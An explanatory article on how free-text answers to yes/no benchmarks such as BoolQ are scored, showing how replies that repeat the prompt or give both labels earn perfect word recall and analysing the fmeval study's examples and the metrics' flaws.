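# How repeated questions and double answers inflate recall on yes/no benchmarks

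## How free-text answers to yes/no questions are scored

A yes/no benchmark is a set of closed questions with reference answers, the answers its makers recorded as correct. The permitted answers, "yes" and "no" or "True" and "False", are its labels. Researchers use such benchmarks to compare language models, the programs behind chatbots. Older systems were classifiers, which were easy to score because they gave each label a probability and the more likely label was the answer. A language model writes text instead. It may reply "True", "True.", or a sentence containing "True", and a scoring program has to turn the reply into a number. Several scoring rules are widely used, and some replies score 0 under one rule and 1 under another.

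### BoolQ

BoolQ, short for Boolean Questions, is a standard yes/no benchmark. Clark, Lee and colleagues (2019) wanted questions from people who did not already know the answer, so they started with anonymised Google search queries. They kept queries that were long enough, began with one of thirteen words such as "did", "is" or "can", and returned a Wikipedia page among the first five results. A human annotator then discarded unclear or non-factual questions, searched the Wikipedia article for a passage that answered the question, and marked the answer yes or no. This gave about 13,000 questions, and the team added 3,000 more from Natural Questions, an earlier dataset collected the same way. Of the 16,000 questions, 9,400 are for training, 3,200 for development and 3,200 for testing.

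"Yes" is the more common answer, at 62.31% of the training questions. A program that always answers yes gets 62.17% of the development questions and 62.31% of the test questions right, so the baseline is about 62%, not 50%. The reference answers also contain some errors. Three of the paper's authors relabelled 110 questions, settling their disagreements by discussion, and their answers matched the reference answers 90% of the time. Of the mismatches, six were debatable questions and five were annotation errors.

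Clark and colleagues scored systems by accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly. Their best system, built on the language model BERT, reached 80.4%. It was a classifier, so its output needed no interpretation.

Current evaluation software runs BoolQ on models that generate text. Inspect Evals' *BoolQ*, a ready-made version for the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect framework, supplies 3,270 questions with their passages and reports simple accuracy. Amazon's fmeval library leaves out the passage by default, so BoolQ tests the model's existing knowledge. The sample record in Vector Institute's *BoolQ*, a documentation page, has the value "false" where the original paper would have "no". A program that compares words would find no match between "Yes" and "True", so the prompt has to specify which labels to use.

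### From prompt to score

*Evaluating Large Language Models with fmeval* (Schwöbel, Vasist and colleagues, 2024) gives a prompt template with an instruction to respond to the following question, the valid answers ("True" or "False"), and a slot for the question. One BoolQ question used in the slot is "Are garlic and onion in the same family?", with the reference answer "True".

The strictest scoring rule, exact match, gives a reply 1 if it equals the reference answer and 0 otherwise. If the reference answer is "True", the reply "The answer is True." gets 0. So does "True.", because of the full stop. This is harsh, so most scoring programs clean up the reply and the reference answer before comparing them.

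The usual clean-up, or normalisation, goes back to *SQuAD* (2016), the paper on the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, whose metrics ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". A SQuAD-style script on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and code, has the steps in order:

1. Put everything in lower case.
2. Delete punctuation.
3. Replace articles with a space.
4. Collapse repeated spaces.

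Quasi-exact match lowercases the reply and the reference answer, removes punctuation and articles, and then checks whether the two are identical. Schwöbel and colleagues took it from *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM, 2022), a large evaluation suite. The reference answer becomes "true", so the reply "True." now scores 1. "The answer is True." still scores 0 because it becomes "answer is true".

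Word-overlap metrics give partial credit. Let *n* be the number of words in the normalised reply, *r* the number in the normalised reference answer, and *m* the number they share. Then:

- word precision = *m* / *n*, the share of the reply's words that belong to the reference answer
- word recall = *m* / *r*, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the reply
- word F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), their harmonic mean, which simplifies to 2*m* / (*n* + *r*)

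If the answer and the reference share no words, F1 is 0. If the answer is "answer is true" and the reference is "true", one of the answer's three words matches, so precision is 1/3. The reference's only word is matched, so recall is 1 and F1 is 1/2.

In *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models*, Shiono, Miyawaki and colleagues (2025) count a repeated word only as many times as it appears in both texts, and the Hugging Face script does the same. The answer "True True", scored against the reference "True", therefore has one shared word out of two, which gives a precision of 1/2.

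The table below compares four possible replies, as if each answered a different question with the reference answer "True".

| Reply | Exact match | Quasi-exact match | Word precision | Word recall | Word F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| True. | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The answer is True. | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 |
| False. | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.625 |

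A person marking these would give three out of four. Only word recall gives the same score, which is the argument for using it. *Accuracy*, the Amazon Web Services documentation page for the same metrics, recommends recall for verbose models because it does not penalise extra words.

The bottom row shows each metric averaged over all the questions. The program computes F1 for each reply before averaging, so readers can't calculate the published F1 from the published precision and recall. In this example, the mean F1 is 0.625, but the harmonic mean of the average precision (0.58) and average recall (0.75) is 0.66. AWS samples 100 prompts from a dataset by default, which gives a standard error of about five percentage points at an accuracy near 62%. Using all 3,270 questions in the Inspect version would reduce it to less than one point.

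Partial credit made sense for SQuAD, where the task was to copy a passage from a Wikipedia article. When one person's answers were scored against other people's, exact match was 77.0% and F1 was 86.8%. Most mismatches involved inessential words, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough". A yes/no label is a single word, so it can't be partly right. *A Survey on Machine Reading Comprehension* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2020) notes that researchers seldom use even exact match on multiple-choice tests, because an answer there cannot contain only part of the correct one. That applies to systems that pick an option. A model that writes sentences can still get an overlap score between 0 and 1, but when the label is one word, that score measures how much else the model wrote.

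The details of normalisation affect these scores. Shiono and colleagues also delete the word "answer", which would raise the precision of "The answer is True." from 1/3 to 1/2 and its F1 to 2/3. The Hugging Face script deletes punctuation without putting a space in its place, so a reply that begins "True.Both" becomes "trueboth" and no longer contains the label as a separate word. Removing articles can also cause errors. In *IndoNutriQA* (2026), a benchmark on clinical nutrition in Indonesian, it strips the "A" from "vitamin A", so exact match can't distinguish the vitamin from the bare word "vitamin". Article removal doesn't affect the labels "True", "False", "yes" and "no", but it does affect multiple-choice tests with letter labels. A correct "A" normalises to an empty string, so the Hugging Face script finds no shared words and returns an F1 of 0.

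The official worked examples contain mistakes. Schwöbel and colleagues score the reply "the Antarctic" against the reference answer "Antarctic" and report a precision of 1/2 and an F1 of 2/3. Their own rule removes articles before scoring, which leaves one word on each side and makes both scores 1. Their quasi-exact match score of 1 for the same reply does follow the rule. The AWS page counts "in Antarctica" as a quasi-exact match for "Antarctica", although "in" is not an article and should have stayed. Anyone who wants to reproduce a published score should therefore work from the code rather than the written description.

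The formulas have hardly changed in ten years. *BOS Summary* (November 2026) uses the same normalisation and three equations for QuAC, a dataset of conversational questions.

### Three things that go by the name of recall

Word recall measures how many of the reference answer's words appear in a single reply. Containment match gives a reply 1 if the whole reference answer appears anywhere in it, and 0 otherwise. Schwöbel and colleagues use containment match in fmeval's test of factual knowledge. For example, any continuation of the prompt "Berlin is the capital of" that contains "Germany" scores 1.

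Word recall and containment match can differ when the reference answer has several words. If the reference is "Tata Group", the reply "Tata Motors" has a word recall of 1/2 and a containment match of 0. The reply "a group named Tata" has a word recall of 1, because word order does not count, but its containment match is also 0.

Word recall and containment match are identical when the reference answer is one word. In that case *r* is 1 and *m* can only be 0 or 1, so word recall, *m* / *r*, is 1 if the word is in the reply and 0 if it is not. Word recall on BoolQ is therefore a containment test. Schwöbel and colleagues describe recall as a measure of whether the reply contains the correct answer, which is exact for one-word answers but only approximate for longer ones.

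Substring matching and word recall can give slightly different results. The code on the *custom scorers* page of UK AISI's Inspect documentation searches for the reference answer as a string of characters, even inside other words. The reply "untrue" therefore matches the reference answer "true", and "I do not know" matches "no" in both "not" and "know". Word recall, which compares whole words, is 0 in both cases.

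Class recall counts questions rather than words. For the yes class, it is the share of questions whose correct answer is yes that the program scored as answered yes. It is calculated over a dataset and is not defined for a single reply. Every reply must be converted to a label before class recall can be calculated.

Class recall and word recall can differ for the same set of answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with one bare label each. The correct answer is yes for 62 of them, and the model gets 56 of those right. The correct answer is no for the other 38, and the model gets 19 of those right. Class recall for yes is 56/62, or 0.90. Word recall is 1 for each of the 75 correct replies and 0 for the rest, so its average is 0.75, which equals the accuracy. If a report gives "recall" on a yes/no benchmark without specifying which kind, it could mean either number.

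The fmeval library computes class recall for its classification task, in which the model sorts clothing reviews. By default, it pools the counts over all classes, so pooled recall equals accuracy if every reply gets exactly one label. For two-class problems, AWS recommends the "binary" setting, which uses the ordinary definition of recall.

### Scoring the whole reply or an extracted label

All the metrics for single replies compare two pieces of text, and the evaluator decides what to use as the model's text. It can be the entire reply or only a label extracted from the reply by a parser, which is a rule or program that extracts one label from free text.

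UK AISI's *Standard Scorers*, Inspect's list of built-in scoring functions, includes some that score the whole output and others that extract an answer first. The "includes" function checks whether the reference answer appears anywhere in the output, while "exact" requires the whole output to equal the reference answer after normalisation. The "pattern" function extracts an answer with a search pattern written by the evaluator, and "answer" is for prompts that tell the model to finish with "ANSWER:" and its choice. The F1 function can work either way because its extraction step is optional. When a model has reasoned aloud, *BOS Summary* scores only the text after "Answer:".

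Once a parser has reduced "The answer is True." to "True", the prediction and the reference are each one word, so exact match, precision, recall and F1 are all 1 if the words match and 0 if they don't. The five columns of the table above become identical, and their shared average over questions is accuracy as Clark and colleagues used the term.

A reply is invalid if the parser can't extract a single label from it, and the evaluator has to decide how to score it. Inspect marks a reply without the required pattern as incorrect, records the reason as an invalid format, and counts it as 0 in the average. The parser in fmeval's classification task searches the reply for any valid label and returns "unknown" if there is none. A poorly designed parsing rule can also pick a label that wasn't the model's answer.

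fmeval groups BoolQ under question answering with datasets that have open-ended answers, although BoolQ has only two labels and could be treated as a classification task. For question answering, fmeval applies the metrics to the whole normalised reply without parsing it first. Using this setup, Schwöbel and colleagues found three models with high word recall and much lower scores on every other metric.

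## The fmeval study: models that repeated the question or answered "False True"

The three models appeared in a demonstration of fmeval. Schwöbel and colleagues, most of them at Amazon Web Services, wanted to show how a customer could use the software to choose a model for question answering. They tested seven models, anonymized as model-1 to model-7. Model-1 and model-2 ran on other companies' services, model-3 on Amazon Bedrock, and model-4 to model-7 on SageMaker JumpStart, an Amazon service for deploying ready-made models.

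Each model answered 100 questions each from BoolQ, NaturalQuestions and TriviaQA, whose questions were written by trivia enthusiasts. The team used fmeval's default prompts and settings, without passages. They expected the resulting scores to be a lower bound on what each model could achieve with a better prompt. That makes sense for exact match but does not hold for word recall. A model that repeats a prompt containing both labels already gets full marks, so a better prompt that made it commit to one label could only lower its score.

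Averaged over the three datasets, model-1, model-2 and model-3 did best on every metric. Model-4, model-5 and model-6 had high word recall but much lower scores on the other metrics. The team plotted the recall scores without printing the numbers, so the exact size of the gap is unknown. They read the models' replies to find out what caused it.

### The garlic and onion question

The printed example is the garlic and onion question, with the reference answer "True". Its prompt begins "Respond to the following question" and names both labels before the question itself. The three models replied as follows:

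- Model-4 answered "False" and then repeated the whole prompt. It went on to write "Answer: False", and added that garlic and onion are in the same family but not closely related.
- Model-5 answered "True", repeated the whole prompt and wrote "Answer: True". It then ran on into "True False" and the web address of a writing service.
- Model-6 wrote "False True" and a comma.

Model-4 and model-5 produced repeated input, a reply that repeats the prompt, including any labels in it. Model-6 produced a double answer, which gives both labels without choosing one. All three replies contain the word "True", so each gets a word recall of 1.

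Schwöbel and colleagues thought a human would probably consider such answers invalid. That is clearly right for model-6. Model-4 did choose a label, but it gave the wrong one both times, and its own explanation contradicts it. Model-5's answer is more debatable, because it gave the correct label at the start and again after "Answer:", and a lenient marker might ignore the rest.

Schwöbel and colleagues give no counts of these replies. They write that model-4 and model-5 "tend to" repeat the input and that they "regularly" saw double answers from model-6, but they print only one reply per model, all to the same question. The models are anonymous, so nobody outside the team can repeat the test.

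Their explanation also covers only part of the result. Repeating a BoolQ prompt guarantees a match because the prompt lists the possible answers. A typical NaturalQuestions or TriviaQA question does not contain its answer, so repeating it would not help much. If recall was high on those datasets too, it is more likely because the models wrote long replies that included the right answer.

### Model-4's scores

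Schwöbel and colleagues reproduce the first page of an automatically generated report on model-4, which has these scores:

| Dataset | Word F1 | Exact match | Quasi-exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.092 | 0 | 0.04 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.089 | 0 | 0 |
| TriviaQA | 0.128 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

A quasi-exact match of 0.04 on 100 BoolQ questions means that four replies contained only the correct label after normalisation. Exact match was 0, so those four replies originally had something extra, such as a full stop.

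The other 96 replies had an average F1 score of about 0.054. The garlic and onion reply has about 32 words after normalisation and would score 0.06, so its length seems fairly typical. The other replies may not have repeated the prompt, though, since any long reply containing the right label would score about the same.

The report also includes a robustness test, which adds typos, random capitals or stray spaces to each prompt and measures how much the score changes. On BoolQ, model-4 had a quasi-exact match of 0.02 on the clean prompts, and the average change was 0.046. The questions it had already matched can account for at most 0.02 of that change. The rest must come from questions where it failed on the clean prompt but gave a bare, correct label when the prompt contained errors. Either small changes to the prompt affect whether model-4 stops after the label, or its replies vary between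 runs even when the prompt stays the same.

Neither table includes word recall, which on its own would have made model-4 look good. A customer who saw only this page would have thought the model was hopeless. Schwöbel and colleagues concluded that using more than one metric had exposed the behaviour, and that users could try to fix it by changing the prompt or drop the models. Their imaginary customer shortlisted model-2 and model-3. In its documentation page *Model evaluation results*, AWS also tells users to compare several metrics.

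### Why the models replied this way

Schwöbel and colleagues describe the replies but did not test what caused them. The printed examples fit some possible causes better than others.

The software may have added the prompt to the models' replies. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models, has a text-generation pipeline that returns the prompt and the reply together unless the user sets an option called return_full_text to False. Its developers added the option about five years ago, in *Adding a new `return_full_text` parameter to TextGenerationPipeline*, and kept the old behaviour as the default so that existing code would still work. People continued to overlook this default, and LangChain, another library that uses the pipeline, later corrected its documentation in *HuggingFace pipeline returns the prompt if return_full_text is not set*.

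Defaults differ in other software. With the lower-level generate() function in Transformers, the result depends on the model. In the forum post *Generate() returns full prompt plus answer*, alexszen reported getting the prompt back from Mistral and phi-2 but not from flan-t5. vLLM, a program for serving models, leaves the prompt out by default. On JumpStart, where the three models ran, users can choose for each request whether the output includes the prompt. AWS's example code for Falcon 2 turns this option off, but its chatbot notebook, *SageMaker JumpStart Foundation Models*, turns it on.

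A returned prompt is easy to mistake for something the model wrote. In the forum thread *Llama-2 7B-hf repeats context of question directly from input prompt*, the suggested fix was to set return_full_text to False. *Llama3 8b instruct not answering question* describes a model on a SageMaker endpoint that also kept repeating the question, but the cause is unclear.

A returned prompt doesn't explain the garlic and onion replies. It would come before the model's first word, but model-4 and model-5 gave a label before the prompt, and model-6's reply doesn't contain the prompt. Some of the replies the team didn't print could still have included a returned prompt.

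The order fits better with a model that continues the text instead of only answering the question. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time by predicting what comes next. Until developers train it to follow instructions, it continues a prompt as if it were the beginning of a document. After an instruction, a question and the word "False", another quiz item is a plausible continuation, and a copy of the first is the easiest to predict. Both models then added "Answer:", which is not in the prompt, and answered their own copy of the question. Schwöbel and colleagues refer to testing "base models", which often means models without instruction training, but they may only have meant models that the customer had not yet customised.

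Once a model starts copying its prompt, it tends to keep going. Okulska, Naskręcki and colleagues (2026), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, studied this in small instruction-tuned models. They took 128 prompts that the models had not copied in screening, forced each reply to begin with the first few tokens of the prompt, and let the model continue. After five forced tokens, Gemma 3n E4B went on to copy at least 40% of the prompt in 39.9% of its replies, and the full-precision OLMo-2 1B did so in 7.7%.

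Okulska and colleagues traced the copying to induction heads, parts of the model that find an earlier passage matching the latest words and copy what followed it. Disabling the 16 heads with the highest copying scores in Gemma reduced the number of copied prompts from 764 to 0, while disabling 16 random heads left 715. Text remembered from training seemed to matter less. Induction heads would explain how model-4 got from "Respond to the" to the end of the prompt, but not why it wrote "Respond" in the first place. Okulska and colleagues leave what starts the copying to future work.

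A missing stop rule probably contributed. Generation ends when the model produces a special end token, reaches a length limit or writes a stop string set by the user. Without a length limit, the model continues until it produces the end token, according to OpenVINO's *OpenAI API completions endpoint*, the documentation for another model server. Users often have to add their own stop strings. *Deploy Falcon 180B on Amazon SageMaker*, by Schmid, uses a marker that opens the user's turn. Schwöbel and colleagues do not report their length limit or any stop strings. If generation had stopped at the first full stop, model-4's reply would have been "False" and model-5's "True".

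Output length limits can also change the score. vLLM's default limit of 16 tokens would have cut off model-4's reply somewhere in the repeated instructions, so its word recall would have depended on whether "True" appeared before the cut.

Double answers are harder to explain. The prompt has "True" before "False" and model-6's reply reverses them, so the model did not simply copy the labels. It may have answered "False" and then continued as if answering another question, or it may have been writing a list of labels. A list would fit with the comma and with the "True False" at the end of model-5's reply. These are guesses from one printed example. Model-6 could handle only 1,024 tokens at a time, which was short even in 2024, so it may have been an old or small model.

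### Whether newer models still do this

The evidence on models from 2025 and 2026 is indirect. Okulska and colleagues measured how often six small models copied their prompts, using two sets of 384 prompts. For the first set, they had models write short texts and kept those that the same model copied, at least in part, in one or more of ten attempts. For the second, they fed each reply back to the model as a new prompt ten times and kept the last reply. The table shows the share of replies that began with at least 40% of the prompt. The temperature was 0, so the model always picked the most likely next token.

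| Model | Prompts selected for copying | Prompts from recycled replies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.00% | 0.52% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.26% | 3.65% |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 2.34% | 9.11% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.26% | 1.56% |
| OLMo-2 13B | 1.04% | 1.56% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 5.73% | 12.50% |

A compressed version of SmolLM2 reached 15.36%. In most cases the models copied more at low temperatures than at a temperature of 1, which matters because evaluators often set the temperature to 0 to make results repeatable.

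These rates are a poor guide to how often a model would repeat a BoolQ question. Okulska and colleagues chose prompts that were likely to cause copying, and many were statements with no question to answer, so ordinary questions might produce less of it. But they counted only replies that started with the prompt, so they would not have counted the replies from model-4 and model-5, which started with a label.

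Larger models also repeat questions, but usually as part of their reasoning. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) reports that models trained with reinforcement learning to reason often learn to repeat parts of the user's request. *Echoes as Anchors* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined three open models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and found that 71–86% of their reasoning traces began by restating the problem, typically what it asks for.

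This kind of repetition seems to help. When Hao and colleagues inserted a restatement into traces that had led to wrong answers, two reasoning models gained 7.9 to 10.4 percentage points in exact match, while a base model without reasoning training did not improve. But if the program scores the reasoning as well as the final answer, a model that restates a yes/no prompt may name both labels before it answers, and get a word recall of 1 whichever answer it gives.

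There is even less evidence about double answers. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, counts a reply as invalid if it gives several incompatible letters and no clear final answer. Evaluators evidently still plan for such replies, but the rule doesn't show how often they occur.

The rate of malformed output varies a lot between models. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026), a study of the preferences that models express, five of the eight models gave a usable answer on more than 97% of the scored calls. Hermes gave a usable answer on 37.1% and malformed output on 54.3%, though malformed output is not limited to double answers. About a third of all Hermes replies reached the length limit.

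## Why an output that names both answers gets perfect recall

A reply that contains both "True" and "False" has a word recall of 1 on every BoolQ question. The argument has three steps:

1. The reference answer is a single word, so word recall is 1 if that word is in the reply and 0 if it isn't.
2. The reply contains both of the possible reference answers.
3. Word recall is therefore 1 if the correct answer is "True", and also 1 if it is "False".

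Once a reply contains the reference word, extra words cannot lower its recall. Shiono and colleagues note that, in their own scoring, such words reduce only precision and F1.

The reply "True False" carries no information about the correct answer, and a model could write it without reading the question. Always answering "True" is just as uninformative, but it gets no credit when the answer is no, so its word recall on BoolQ is about 0.62. Rewording every question to reverse its answer would lower that score to about 0.38, but "True False" would still score 1.

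### Expected scores

The table shows the average scores for four ways of answering BoolQ questions. Quasi-exact match would equal exact match in every row.

| Reply | Exact match | Word precision | Word recall | Word F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One label, correct on a share *a* of the questions | *a* | *a* | *a* | *a* |
| Always "True" | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| "True False" | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.67 |
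| The prompt repeated (garlic and onion question) | 0 | 0.06 | 1 | 0.12 |

The last row depends on the length of the prompt. After normalisation, the instructions for the garlic and onion question become "respond to following question valid answers are true or false" (ten words), and the question becomes "are garlic and onion in same family" (seven words). "Are" appears in both, so the prompt has 16 distinct words. One of them is the reference answer, so precision is 1/16 and F1 is 2/17, or 0.12.

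Other questions give similar results. The instructions always supply ten distinct words, so if the question adds *q* new ones, F1 is 2 / (11 + *q*). The garlic and onion question adds six. Another BoolQ question that Schwöbel and colleagues print, "Is there a difference between sweating and perspiring?", adds seven, for an F1 of 0.11. Even a question that added no new words would give an F1 of only 2/11, or 0.18.

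Longer prompts lower F1 further but do not change recall. In a second test, Schwöbel and colleagues put a reference text before each question. Their printed example adds one sentence about perspiration, which brings the sweating prompt to 31 distinct words. A model that repeated this prompt would get an F1 of 0.06 and a word recall of 1.

### Whether repeated words count

The total of 16 includes "are" only once. Shiono and colleagues would count it twice, giving a precision of 1/17 and an F1 of 0.11. *Natural Language Toolkit*, Loper and Bird's Python library for language processing, defines the scores over sets, so each distinct word counts once.

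fmeval seems to count distinct words too, judging by the worked examples that AWS publishes. In one, the model Falcon 40B has to say when the film *Inception* came out, and the reference answer is "July 16, 2010". The reply gives the right date, repeats the question, and goes on asking and answering questions about the film until it breaks off. After normalisation it has about 155 words but only 28 distinct ones. AWS reports a precision of 0.11, which is 3/28. Counting every word would give 0.02.

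In a second AWS example, a model is asked to name influential people in technology. Seven of the reply's 26 distinct words appear in the reference answer, and the reported precision is 7/26, or 0.27. Dividing by all 39 words, including repeats, would give 0.18.

Repetition does not lower a score that counts only distinct words. A model that repeated its prompt ten times would get the same scores as one that repeated it once, and "True True True" would have a precision of 1 when the correct answer is "True".

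Counting only distinct words also changes the estimate for model-4. The F1 of 0.06 given earlier for its garlic and onion reply was based on every word, including repeats. The reply has 22 distinct words, so fmeval would give it 2/23, or 0.09. Model-4's BoolQ replies that failed quasi-exact match had an average F1 of about 0.054, so either they were typically longer than the printed reply or some of them lacked the correct label.

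### The F1 threshold of two-thirds

F1 is meant to penalize this kind of reply, and it does lower the score of a repeated prompt from 1 to about 0.12. It penalizes double answers much less, giving "True False" an F1 of 2/3 on every question. A model that gives exactly one label per question has an average F1 equal to its accuracy, so always answering "True False" scores higher than any such model with an accuracy below 2/3.

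On BoolQ, the double answer would beat a model that always gives the majority answer, which scores 62%, but not Clark and colleagues' best system, which scores 80.4%. Always answering yes would also beat the double answer on a benchmark where more than two-thirds of the answers are yes.

A model that answers correctly in a sentence can score lower than one that always outputs "True False". A reply with *n* distinct words, including the correct label, gets an F1 of 2 / (*n* + 1), so "True False" gets 2/3. "The answer is True." has three words after normalisation, so a model that answered every question correctly in this form would average 0.5.

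The same thing happens in a worked example from Shiono and colleagues. They score "the movie review is positive." against "positive" and get an F1 of 0.4. The reply "positive negative" would get 0.67. Their prompts tell the model which of two labels to write, and they treat a higher F1 as a sign that it follows instructions better. They also test the model with meaningless labels ("foo" and "bar") and with the labels swapped, so that "negative" is the correct output for a positive review. A model that always wrote both labels would score 0.67 in all three versions despite ignoring the instruction.

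Double answers can also raise the scores of models that are already above the threshold. Suppose a model reliably gets 40% of the questions right and guesses the rest with a coin flip. If it gives one label per question, its accuracy and F1 are both 0.70. If it writes "True False" instead of guessing, its F1 rises to 0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3, or 0.80, and its word recall rises from 0.70 to 1, even though it is no better at answering the questions.

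AWS's *Question and answer for model evaluation in Amazon Bedrock* lists "NLP-F1" as the metric that Bedrock, a commercial service, computes for accuracy on BoolQ. If that is the same word-level F1, a model that always replied "True False" would have a reported accuracy of 0.67.

HotpotQA is a dataset of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. Its scoring script, *hotpot evaluate v1*, has a special rule for questions whose reference answer is "yes" or "no": a reply that doesn't equal the reference after normalisation gets 0 for precision, recall and F1. "Yes No" therefore scores 0, but so does "The answer is yes." The rule doesn't cover "true" and "false", so on BoolQ with those labels the script would use the ordinary formulas and give "True False" an F1 of 2/3.

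### When the effect disappears

Repeating the prompt earns recall only if the prompt names the labels. Without the sentence about valid answers, the garlic and onion prompt contains neither "True" nor "False", so repeating it gives a word recall of 0. If the prompt named only "True", repeating it would give 0.62 on average, the same as always answering "True". A double answer gets perfect recall whatever the prompt contains, because the model supplies both labels itself. Removing the labels from the prompt may also lead a model to reply "Yes" when the reference is "True", and that correct answer would score 0.

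When there are three labels, "Yes No Maybe" still has a word recall of 1, but its precision is 1/3 and its F1 is 1/2. In general, listing all *L* labels gives an F1 of 2 / (*L* + 1). With three labels, a model can raise its average F1 by leaving out one that is correct for less than a quarter of the questions. For example, if "maybe" is correct for a tenth of the questions, "Yes No" gets an F1 of 2/3 on the other nine-tenths, so its average F1 is 0.60 and its average word recall is 0.90.

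If the labels are phrases and the prompt lists them in full, repeating the prompt still gives a recall of 1. A label that contains another can also inflate recall. With the labels "supported" and "not supported", a model that wrongly answers "not supported" gets full recall because the reply includes the word "supported", even though the model named only one answer.

When the reference answer is longer, repeating the question usually gets only partial credit, but that credit can be substantial. AWS's reference answer for the technology question is a sentence of 15 distinct words that begins "Influential people in technology include". The question has nine distinct words, four of which are in the reference, so a model that only repeated the question would have a recall of 4/15, or 0.27. Its F1 would be 0.33, compared with 0.34 for the actual reply, which names Steve Jobs and Bill Gates.

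Repeating the question doesn't help when the question is open and its answer isn't in the prompt. In another AWS example, the question is who the greatest musician of all time is, and the reference answer is "Michael Jackson". The model repeats the question and names 18 musicians and bands, but not Michael Jackson, and scores 0 on every metric. Listing candidates works on a yes/no question because two words cover every possible answer.

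Some open questions contain their own answers. "Who was born first, Ada Lovelace or Charles Babbage?" names both candidates, so repeating it gives a recall of 1. In AWS's *fmeval.eval_algorithms.factual_knowledge*, the code page for the containment test, the prompt "Berlin is the capital of" can have two accepted answers, "Germany" and "Berlin", because Berlin is also a federal state. By default, a reply passes if it contains either answer, so a model that only repeated the prompt would score 1.

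The code has another setting that requires a reply to contain every listed answer, for example when a question asks for the three primary colours. A reply that listed red, orange, yellow, green and blue would pass. Scoring a yes/no question requires marking a reply wrong if it contains an extra answer, and neither setting allows that.

Yes/no questions are the most exposed because their possible answers are few, known in advance, usually named in the prompt, and one word each. The labels are also ordinary words, so an output that explains its answer can contain both by accident, as in "False, although it is true that both plants are bulbs." F1 penalizes listing every label least when there are only two. But recall alone is inflated more when there are more labels, because listing them all raises it from 1/2 for random guessing to 1 with two labels, and from 1/3 to 1 with three.

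### The missing space after "False."

Normalisation can also remove the model's own answer. Schwöbel and colleagues print model-4's reply with no space after the first full stop, so it begins "False.Respond to". A script that deletes punctuation without adding a space, as the Hugging Face one does, turns the first two words into "falserespond", so any match has to come from later in the reply.

This made no difference to the garlic and onion score, because the reference was "True" and the repeated prompt contained it. But if the correct answer had been "False" and the model had stopped after repeating the prompt, it would have answered correctly and got a word recall of 1, with the matching "False" coming from the instructions. A model that gave the same correct answer without repeating the prompt, as in "False.They belong to different families", would get 0.

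The available code suggests that fmeval behaves this way. In its comments on the containment test, AWS links to the SQuAD script as one of the examples its normalisation follows. The normalisation code in PyTerrier, a toolkit for search experiments, is credited to the same script and doesn't add a space either.

The *Inception* example also supports this. The reply includes the film's rating, "PG-13". If normalisation turns it into the single word "pg13", the reply has 28 distinct words and a precision of 0.11, the figure AWS reports. Replacing the hyphen with a space would give 29 distinct words and a precision that rounds to 0.10.

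According to AWS's documentation, fmeval removes line breaks before computing the word scores, but in the *Inception* reply they must still have separated words. A line break follows "2010." both times the model writes it. If fmeval had deleted the break and the full stop without adding a space, "2010" would have run into the next word and recall would have been 2/3 instead of the reported 1. Model-4's original reply may also have had a line break after "False." that the printed version leaves out, in which case its opening answer remained a separate word.

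Containment match avoids the problem because it finds "false" inside "falserespond". But it would also match the "False" in a repeated prompt, so a match doesn't show that "false" was the model's answer.

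## What a gap between recall and the other scores shows

A reply can get full word recall without answering the question, but the metric is useful for questions with open-ended answers, where stricter metrics reject a large share of correct replies. On such questions, high recall with a low exact match usually means that the model was right but wordy.

### The evidence for recall

In *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering*, Adlakha and colleagues (2023) compared automatic metrics with human judgement. They tested Flan-T5, Alpaca, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 on NaturalQuestions, HotpotQA and TopiOCQA, a dataset of conversations. Each prompt included Wikipedia passages from a search system. From each dataset, they took 100 questions for which the search had found the right passage, which gave 1,200 replies across the four models. Two graduate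 students judged each reply and agreed on 92%, and a third settled the rest. The judges accepted 961 replies and rejected 239.

| Metric | Average on accepted replies | Average on rejected replies | Correlation with human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| Word F1 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| Word recall | 0.85 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 as grader | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.67 |

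The last column shows Spearman's rank correlation, which is higher when a metric more consistently scores accepted replies above rejected ones. Word recall did better than every other word-matching metric in the study and a BERT model trained to recognise equivalent answers (0.54).

Exact match did badly because it rejected 78% of the replies that people accepted. It passed only one of the 239 replies that people rejected. F1 was also too strict. With a pass mark of 0.5, it passed 39% of the accepted replies. Elsewhere the paper gives 39% as the share that F1 wrongly failed, but the median F1 on accepted replies was 0.33, so more than half of them must have failed.

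To find out why, the team examined 448 accepted replies with an F1 of 0.3 or less. In 61% of them, the reply just gave more detail than the reference answer. For example, when the reference was "Ars Nova Theater", Alpaca wrote a full sentence naming a composer, a theatre and its city. Recall fixes this problem because it ignores the extra words. It does not help with the next most common type, which made up 11% of the cases. These are questions, such as what the Watergate scandal was, that have many good answers sharing few words with the reference.

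Two 2026 studies found the same weakness in the stricter metrics. Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, scored 171,228 short answers to questions about fictional events, which the models could answer only from the documents in the prompt. As the team added documents, exact match and F1 fell, even when the new documents were copies of the first. The answers had become longer, and exact match fell most for the models whose answers grew most. Word recall did not fall, and it closely followed the verdicts of a model grader, Qwen2.5-32B. The grader and exact match disagreed on 32% of the answers, always because the grader accepted an answer that exact match rejected.

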